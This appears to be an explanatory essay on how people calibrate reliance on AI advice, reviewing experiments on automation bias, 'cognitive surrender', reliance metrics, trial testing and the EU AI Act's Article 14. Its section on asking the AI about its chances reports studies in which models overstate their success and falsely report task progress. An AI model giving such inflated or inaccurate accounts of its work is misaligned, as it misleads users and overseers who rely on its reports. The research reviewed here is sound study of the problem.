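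Parasuraman and Riley classify overreliance as misuse of automation and list workload among the influences on how well people monitor automation. Alberdi et al. (2009) object to the term "over-reliance" because it can mislead people about what causes the errors it describes, and so about how to prevent them. For example, if a nurse misses a problem because three alarms are sounding at once, learning to trust the computer less may not prevent the error.

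Some people fail to catch errors because they would not recognise them. Eleven professionals in Ma and colleagues' study, for example, produced a flawed model without noticing. Someone who cannot recognise an error has almost no chance of finding it by checking, so checking wastes their time however little they trust the AI.

Skipping a check can also be the right decision. If a long track record shows that an AI is right 99% of the time, a check in the earlier example is worth 16 cents and costs $3. One answer in a hundred will still be wrong, and someone who sees only the person accepting that answer could call it automation bias. But the person's trust would be well founded, and checking every answer would cost far more than the errors do.

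### Unfounded trust without automation bias

Unfounded trust does no harm when the AI happens to be good enough. In Spitzer and Holstein's income task, the decision tree was about 20 percentage points more accurate than people in a pre-test. Uninformed participants of similar ability would therefore have done better by passing every record to it, even if their only reason was that it was an AI.

Unfounded trust does little harm when someone checks the work anyway. A bookkeeper who assumes that an AI adds up invoices perfectly may still catch its mistakes because the firm requires them to compare every total with the bank statement.

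When people delegate a task without seeing the output, as in the income task, they cannot accept a wrong answer despite evidence against it. If the result is bad, their mistake was the decision to delegate. An AI agent that sends an email falls between this case and one where the user checks the output before it is used, because the user can find an error in the message afterwards but can no longer prevent it.

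### Fewer people say "I don't know"

Access to an AI's answer can also change whether people answer a question at all. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people. Each participant got six difficult questions about films, such as what colour a turtle was in an Italian cartoon, and could decline to answer any of them. Some participants had access to advice from a language model, Step 3.5 Flash. The researchers had deliberately chosen questions that it nearly always got wrong. Participants never saw the model's name, so they could not look up how reliable it was.

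In the first four experiments, participants decided whether to ask for the AI's answer. In Study 4, the answer appeared automatically. Some participants in the last three experiments earned 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining.

| Experiment | Money at stake? | Declined to answer, without AI | Declined to answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
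|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | No | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| Study 1b | No | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| Study 2 | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| Study 2 | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Study 3 | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| Study 3 | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| Study 4 | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| Study 4 | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

With no money at stake, people with access to the AI were right 9.2% of the time overall, compared with 27.5% for those without it. They therefore gave up some answers they would have got right alone. Confidence, which only Study 2 measured, rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale without payment for accuracy, and from 38 to 74 with payment.

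Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation to a reliable tool cannot explain why people stopped saying "I don't know", because the tool was unreliable. But participants didn't know it was unreliable. When a correct answer gains as much as a wrong one loses, answering is better than saying "I don't know" if the chance of being right is above 50%. The average starting beliefs in earlier experiments were higher than this, at 62% and 75%. A person with such a belief would be mistaken about this AI but would have good reason to use its answer.

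Trust may not be the whole explanation, because the experiments did not measure what participants thought of the AI. Without payment for accuracy, people lost nothing by answering wrongly, so they may have typed in the AI's suggestion simply because it was there. Marcoccia and colleagues also suggest that a fluent answer could suppress the uncertainty that would normally make someone pause.

### What incentives changed

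Money made people somewhat more careful, but less so than would be expected if they had been following the AI only because mistakes cost them nothing. In Study 2 they asked for advice on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4, and in Study 3 on 4.5 instead of 5.3, and more of their answers were correct. In Study 4 they could not avoid the advice, so the rise in accuracy from 7% to 14% suggests that they rejected it more often.

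Payment had less effect on how often people declined to answer. In Study 2, the change was too small to distinguish from zero. In Study 3, which showed a reminder of the payments with every question, the share who declined rose by six percentage points with the AI and nine without it. The researchers had predicted that access to the AI would weaken the effect of payment on declining, but found no evidence of this in any of the three experiments.

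The results in the table imply that participants with money at stake lost about 1 cent per question without the AI and about 6 cents with it. These are small sums, and larger ones might have changed behaviour more.

### Why wrong advice cannot show the net effect

An experiment in which the AI's advice is almost always wrong can show that people will accept an AI's wrong answers. But it can't tell us whether people are better off with AI advice in general, because it leaves out the cases in which the advice helps, such as when someone replaces "I don't know" with a correct answer.

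If people who received correct advice answered correctly 90% of the time, an AI would improve overall accuracy if it were right on more than about 23% of questions, since people's accuracy was 9.2% with wrong advice and 27.5% with none. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash the same six questions, all three failed the hardest one but were often right on the others. Participants with access to one of those models might well have done better than people working alone. Nobody has tested whether people would be as quick to stop answering "I don't know" if the AI were usually right.

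### "Cognitive surrender" to right and wrong answers

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) included correct advice. Participants worked on seven puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this type, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people answer that the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

In the first of three experiments, 121 people worked on puzzles alone and 238 could consult a chatbot built on OpenAI's GPT-4o. For each puzzle, hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random, with a short explanation. Those with the chatbot consulted it on just over half the puzzles and followed 93% of its correct answers and 80% of its wrong ones.

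People working alone solved 46% of the puzzles. Those who could consult the chatbot solved 71% when it was set to give correct answers and 32% when it was set to give wrong ones. Both figures include puzzles on which they did not consult it. Shaw and Nave call this pattern "cognitive surrender", by which they mean adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny.

The 80% figure overstates the chatbot's influence, because many people would have given the tempting answer anyway. If participants did as well on the puzzles where they ignored the chatbot as people without a chatbot did, then those who consulted it and were given a wrong answer solved about 19% of those puzzles, compared with 46% for people without a chatbot. The wrong answer would then have kept them from solving the puzzle about 27% of the time, or in roughly a third of the cases in which they followed it.

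The chatbot was wrong about half the time, yet people with access to it solved about 51% of the puzzles overall, five points more than people without it. By the same calculation, a chatbot that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles would have raised accuracy. Average confidence rose twelve points, from 65% to 77%, which was more than people's results justified.

Shaw and Nave did not observe how carefully people examined the chatbot's answers. They count a case as surrender whenever someone consulted the chatbot and followed a wrong answer. Across the three experiments, this happened in 73% of the cases where the chatbot was wrong. Some of these people may have reasoned badly rather than stopped reasoning. They may have worked through the puzzle, reached the tempting answer themselves and taken the chatbot's answer as confirmation.

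The paper also proposes that AI now acts as a third system of thought, alongside intuition and deliberation. In *Before You Think*, Bergamaschi Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues (2026) argue that this theory faces significant challenges and favour a different one. The effect of wrong answers on accuracy does not depend on which theory is right.

In the second experiment, a limit of 30 seconds per puzzle made people less accurate but did not clearly change how often they followed wrong advice (72%, compared with 75% without a limit). This is some evidence against the idea that people accept an AI's mistakes mainly because they are in a hurry. The third experiment paid people for correct answers and told them after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the control group, and also followed its correct answers slightly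 more often. The money may have made them try harder, but the feedback also let them learn how reliable the chatbot was, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

### The role of prior trust

People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow its wrong answers. In the first experiment, a person whose trust was one standard deviation higher had about 3.5 times the odds of following a wrong answer after consulting the chatbot. People who scored higher on a short intelligence test were less likely to follow wrong answers.

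The study covered in Dolan (2026) did not measure prior trust, because participants rated their trust after the puzzles. The headline, *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, nevertheless presents trust as the cause. People who had relied on the chatbot and believed their answers were right had a reason to rate AI highly afterwards, and those in the first two experiments received no feedback that could have corrected them. The result fits both the idea that trust leads people to accept errors and the idea that unnoticed errors leave trust intact.

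### How often people check

A person who follows a wrong answer may have checked it and missed the error. Shaw and Nave's data cannot distinguish people who did this from people who did not check at all, and Marcoccia and colleagues did not record whether participants looked for the answers elsewhere. Neither paper shows how often people check AI output in ordinary work.

Marcoccia and colleagues cite a 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues in which knowledge workers reported putting less mental effort into critical thinking when they used generative AI. Less effort probably means less checking, but self-reported effort is an uncertain measure of how much people check. The novices in Ma and colleagues' study were less involved in their work with the AI agent than they had said they usually were, so people may also overestimate how carefully they check. Records of what users do, such as how often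 they open a cited source or repeat a calculation, would be better evidence.

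## How reliance can be calibrated without a track record

Checking every answer would catch many of an AI's errors, but it would use up much of the time the AI saves. Without a track record, people need another way to decide which answers to accept. They can run a trial, look for other people's tests, ask the AI how likely it is to be right, or work in a way that makes them think before accepting an answer.

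Leaving aside the effort saved, reliance is calibrated when a person follows the AI on exactly those questions where

chance that the AI is right, given what the person can see > chance that the person is right, given the same information

The information available to users matters because even an excellent AI sometimes makes a mistake that they cannot detect from what is on the screen. A user who accepts the wrong answer in such a case has made a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

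### Measuring calibrated reliance

Researchers who know the correct answers can measure how well people do this. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, have people answer a question alone, see the AI's answer and then answer again. They ignore questions on which the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whose judgement the person relied on. They use the others to calculate two rates:

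relative AI reliance = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's correct one / cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

relative self-reliance = correct answers kept against wrong advice / cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

In the made-up example below, Ana and Ben answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. Each gets 60 right alone, and the AI gets 75 right.

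| | Questions | Ana follows the AI | Ben follows the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person and AI both right | 45 | not counted | not counted |
| Person and AI both wrong | 10 | not counted | not counted |
| Person wrong, AI right | 30 | 15 | 20 |
| Person right, AI wrong | 15 | 5 | 10 |
| **Relative AI reliance** | | 50% | 67% |
| **Relative self-reliance** | | 67% | 33% |
| **Final accuracy** | | 70% | 70% |

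Ana and Ben both score higher than the 60% they get alone, but each would have scored 75% by accepting every answer the AI gave. Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either does alone, so neither Ana's nor Ben's reliance is appropriate by this definition.

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) applies similar measures to chatbot advice on law-school admission questions. Since these questions have several possible answers, a person can switch from one wrong answer to another. The paper counts this as overreliance, because the person gains nothing from the advice and might have learned something by working alone.

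The two rates show what Ana and Ben did but not what would help them most. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) starts with how often people follow the AI when they disagree with it, which *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) calls the switch fraction. Ana follows the AI in 20 of 45 disagreements and Ben in 30. The framework then compares each person with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information.

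Suppose 30 of the disagreements concern routine cases, where the AI is right 27 times, and 15 concern unusual cases, where it is right only 3 times. Anyone can see which cases are unusual. The ideal decision-maker follows the AI on the routine cases, keeps their own answer on the unusual ones, and gets 84 of the 100 questions right.

Ana falls 14 points short of this. If she had used her 20 switches only on routine cases, she could have expected to get 76 right. She therefore loses 8 points by following the AI too rarely, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss, and 6 by following it in the wrong cases, which they call discrimination loss. Ben follows the AI as often as the ideal decision-maker does, so his whole 14-point shortfall is discrimination loss. Ana would benefit from learning that the AI is better than she thinks, while Ben needs to learn where it fails.

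Guo and colleagues found a similar problem to Ben's when they reanalysed an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law-school admission questions with an AI's help. The original researchers suspected that explanations had led people to rely on the AI too much. Participants did follow it more often than was ideal, but this did little harm to their performance. Most of the harm came from following it on the wrong questions, so teaching them to be more sceptical in general would not have helped them much.

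The ideal is hard to calculate when every question is different, because nobody knows how much a perfect reader could learn from the text. In their main estimate, Guo and colleagues treat every pattern in the data as knowable, which probably exaggerates discrimination loss. A more cautious estimate supported the same conclusions.

### Running a private trial

The most direct substitute for a track record is a small test on problems whose answers the person already knows. A bookkeeper, for example, could give the AI 30 old invoices with known totals. If the AI's true error rate is *e*, the chance that it gets all 30 right is (1 − *e*)<sup>30</sup>. This is 21% for an error rate of 5% and 4% for an error rate of 10%, so an AI that gets one invoice in ten wrong would rarely pass.

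Statisticians shorten this calculation to the rule of three. After *n* correct answers and no errors, one can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 3/*n*. After 30 correct answers, the error rate could still be as high as about 10%, and lowering that limit to 1% takes about 300. A single mistake among the 30 raises the limit to about 15%.

Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, ran into this limit while auditing a program that grades AI answers. Sánchez checked 25 answers that the program had passed and found no mistakes, but noted that an error rate of up to roughly 13% remained possible. (The rule of three gives 12%; other formulas give slightly different limits.)

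The limit is the worst rate still plausible after the trial, not the best guess. Someone who initially expected 70% accuracy, and gave that belief the weight of 10 observations, should expect about 93% accuracy after 30 correct answers.

The rule also assumes that the trial cases are a random sample of the work the AI will do. If a tenth of the firm's invoices are handwritten, a random sample of 30 will include about three of them, and getting all three right is still consistent with an error rate of up to 63% on handwritten invoices. A bookkeeper who cares about handwritten invoices should test more of them and score them separately. Thirty lines from one invoice are also weaker evidence than thirty invoices, because one bad scan could affect every line. Published exam questions make a poor trial because the answers may have been in the AI's training data. If the provider replaces the model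 behind the product, the bookkeeper may need to start again.

It is worth doing the trial cases oneself before looking at the AI's answers, to see which of the two is more accurate.

### Using independent evaluations

Few people can test an AI on 300 cases, but an outside evaluator can. The results are useful to the extent that the tests resemble the user's work, and the same is true of the accuracy figures that providers publish.

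To measure the effect of a realistic change in conditions, Sánchez had six leading models answer 41 questions about invented financial documents, three times with only the documents they needed and three times with a full folder that included irrelevant ones. All six did worse with the full folder, by between 4 and 18 percentage points. OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol fell from 83% to 79%, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro from 85% to 68%.

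The complexity of the question mattered even more. With the full folder, every model correctly answered at least 92% of the questions Sánchez had designed to need two linked look-ups. On questions that needed five, accuracy ranged from 38% to 71%.

These scores are rough. The grading program marked some correct answers wrong because of their format, for example "$8.4M" instead of "$8.4 million", so the models probably did somewhat better than their scores suggest. Sánchez does not rank the models, because most of the differences between their scores could be due to chance.

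Asking a second AI takes less work than running an evaluation, but the two may share weaknesses. The six models tended to fail on the same questions, although the strength of the correlation depended on how their answers were graded. Agreement between two AIs is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two advisers whose mistakes are unrelated.

### Asking the AI how likely it is to succeed

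Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked language models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. Every model overestimated its success rate, but most tended to give higher estimates for the tasks they could solve than for those they couldn't.

A user can correct for an AI's overconfidence if it is consistent. If the AI's confidence estimates are always 30 points too high, the user can subtract 30, but needs some record of its performance to know the size of the error. If the estimates are the same for good and bad work, no correction will help the user choose what to check.

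The table shows later results for harder work. The averages for Sánchez's experiment are calculated from the published confidence groups and cover the answers for which the model gave a number.

| Task and time of estimate | Model | Average stated chance of being right | Actually right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaddour and colleagues: software repairs, after the work | GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
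| | Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |
| Sánchez: questions on a full folder, with the answer | GPT-5.6-sol | 98% | 79% |
| | Claude Fable 5 | 88% | 81% |

In the software experiment in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a second copy of the same model reviewed each finished repair. Seeing the work did not clearly improve the estimates. For one task, the model estimated a 45% chance of success before the work began, because success depended on knowing the exact name of a setting. The estimate rose to 82% after the model reviewed a plausible-looking repair, but the repair failed.

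Asking the reviewing copy to find bugs, instead of asking whether the repair was correct, reduced overconfidence by up to 15 points. GPT-5.2 Codex's estimates fell about equally for good and bad repairs, so subtracting a fixed amount from each estimate would have had the same effect. The other two models' estimates fell further for bad repairs, though this difference may be due to chance. A user can try this by asking an AI what is wrong with an answer.

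Agreement between the models was a poor sign of accuracy here too. Before the work began, all three made the same prediction, success or failure, for 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Estimates made during a task have similar problems. *Last Step Matters* (2026) reports that average stated confidence halfway through long tasks was 77%, but only 31% of attempts succeeded. In *EmbodiedMonitor*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on simulated household tasks and sometimes made the models' actions fail. The models often reported progress when nothing had changed, or missed setbacks such as losing an object they needed. Yang and colleagues conclude that such reports cannot yet be relied on to calibrate trust, although the models' confidence still helped distinguish their correct judgements from their mistakes.

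Smaller models may be worse at estimating their own success rates. On one set of command-line tasks in *Blind Spots* (2026), GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38.

The best models do better on short questions. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions and scored their confidence with the Brier score, the average of

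(stated probability of being right − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. Someone who guesses among four options and always says "25%" would score 0.1875 on average. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.103, about the same as the one human tester (0.105), but five models did worse than the honest guesser. The score rewards accuracy as well as self-knowledge, so it can't show that the best two models judged themselves as well as the human did.

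Users may also learn more by asking a model how much effort a task would take than by asking how confident it is. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) reports that models' effort ratings were the better predictor of their success.

OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, tells them to express uncertainty when it should affect what the user does. Anthropic's constitution for Claude asks the model not to convey more or less confidence than it has. These are goals for training, and the measurements above show how far particular models fell short of them.

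### How users respond to a confident AI

An AI's confidence can help users only if they respond to it sensibly. In *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025) showed 373 people statements about events such as surgery or a car accident, each with a verdict from a simulated lie detector. The detector rated each statement from −50 (a confident "lie") to 50 (a confident "true"), and participants gave their own verdict on the same scale. The detector was 54% accurate for some participants and 89% accurate for others.

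The more confidently the detector called a statement a lie, the further people's verdicts were from the detector's. Loconte and colleagues conclude that people resist confident accusations, but part of this result comes from how the distance is measured. Someone who ignored the detector and always chose 0 would be 5 points from a verdict of −5 and 45 points from −45.

That can't explain everything, because the size of people's deviations did not vary with confidence when the detector labelled a statement true. People seem to have been especially reluctant to accept accusations, as they were in von Schenk and colleagues' experiment. They did not ignore accusations, though, since the averages imply that people still leaned slightly towards "lie" when the detector labelled a statement a lie.

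When the detector was good, their caution made them less accurate than the detector alone. People with the 89% detector scored 0.76, and the detector alone scored 0.90, on a measure of how well verdicts separate lies from truths, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

The experiment displayed confidence as a position on a scale, so it does not show how participants would react to a chatbot that writes "I'm certain". Participants also knew the detector's accuracy. A confident answer from an AI with no track record may be more persuasive, because the user has no accuracy figure to weigh it against.

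### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

A person who answers before seeing the AI's answer will notice when they disagree. Even if nobody reveals the correct answers, each disagreement on a yes-or-no question means that either the person or the AI is wrong. Ana and the AI disagree on 45 of 100 such questions, so she knows they made at least 45 errors between them, but not how many were hers. Agreement is less informative, because both can make the same mistake.

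There is little evidence that people make better decisions when they answer before seeing the AI's recommendation. In an experiment by Fogliato and colleagues, people predicted whether criminal defendants would be arrested again. Some saw the AI's recommendation from the start, while others made their own prediction first and then revised it. Fogliato and colleagues found no clear difference in accuracy. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the experiment and suggest reconsidering that conclusion, because the best achievable score differed between the two groups.

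Answering before seeing the AI's answer might also make people less willing to change their minds. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Without explanations from the AI, participants who were wrong switched to the AI's correct answer only 30% of the time. But everyone answered first, so the experiment can't show whether the order caused this.

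*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of calibrated reliance, and in 20 of them people answered before seeing the AI's advice. This makes reliance easier to measure, but it doesn't match how people often use chatbots, which is to ask for help before they have an answer of their own. Doing the whole task first also saves no work. A practical compromise is to answer a random sample of cases first, perhaps one in ten, and look closely at any disagreements with the AI.

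### Giving people explanations

An explanation of an AI's answer could help people spot mistakes, or it could make every answer more convincing. Schemmer and colleagues tested this by highlighting the words in each hotel review that had most influenced the AI. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right on exactly half.

People switched to the AI's correct answer 39% of the time with explanations and 30% without, a difference at the edge of statistical significance. They kept their own correct answer against wrong advice about as often in both cases, 69% of the time with explanations and 72% without. Seeing the AI's advice raised accuracy by 2.5 points with explanations and lowered it by 1.6 points without them. This is a small improvement in telling good advice from bad, though people using the AI did not clearly outperform people working alone.

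Other results look more like a general increase in agreement with the AI. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who saw explanations that included examples were more likely to accept correct advice than people who saw explanations based only on features of the case. But they were less likely to keep their own correct answer than people who saw no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations increased appropriate reliance by 2.1 and 3.8 percentage points in two comparisons, but there was no evidence that they helped people distinguish correct from incorrect advice.

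How much people rely on an AI may depend on whether they check the evidence behind its explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), self-reported reliance on the AI was higher among people who used its explanations more often and lower among those who used the underlying evidence more often. These are correlations, so people who already doubted the AI may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

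Explanations can also change how people judge their own competence. In two experiments with professionals, *Knowing (Not) to Know* found that explanations improved this judgement rather than making competent people doubt sound reasoning. In one experiment, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment listing prices, and in the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Participants could delegate each case to an AI without seeing its prediction, and they received no feedback until the end. Some first saw charts and examples showing how the AI used each piece of information.

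The professionals who saw the explanations judged their own ability more accurately, and they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own, which made them less overconfident. An estate agent who learns that the AI gives great weight to something they had ignored has a reason to question their own estimates.

This is unusually close to delegating without a track record, and it suggests that knowing how an AI works can partly replace knowing how well it works. But this knowledge helped because these professionals were overconfident. If the AI's reasoning had been worse than theirs, the same doubts could have led them to delegate work they should have kept.

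In the studies Raees and Papangelis reviewed, measures meant to improve reliance helped in seven, did harm in five and had no clear effect in six. Twenty of the 22 studies used participants without special expertise, so the results for estate agents and finance professionals may not be typical.

### What Article 14 requires, and what a warning can do

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. The design must also allow those people to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. These requirements, like the duty to disclose accuracy, will apply to uses such as hiring and credit from December 2027.

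A provider might warn users that the AI can make mistakes. Participants in Skitka's flight task received such a warning and still missed errors. A general warning can make people follow an AI less often, but it doesn't help them identify which answers are wrong.

A warning that only made Ben follow the AI less often could lower his accuracy. He already follows it in the right number of disagreements, but he can't tell in which ones it is right. If he followed it in 20 disagreements instead of 30, still chosen no better than at random, his expected accuracy would fall from 70% to about 67%. A warning that the AI is usually wrong on unusual cases could raise his accuracy to 84%.

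Article 14 goes further for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. With some exceptions, nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Working separately may matter, because pairs who worked side by side in Skitka's study made about as many errors as people working alone.
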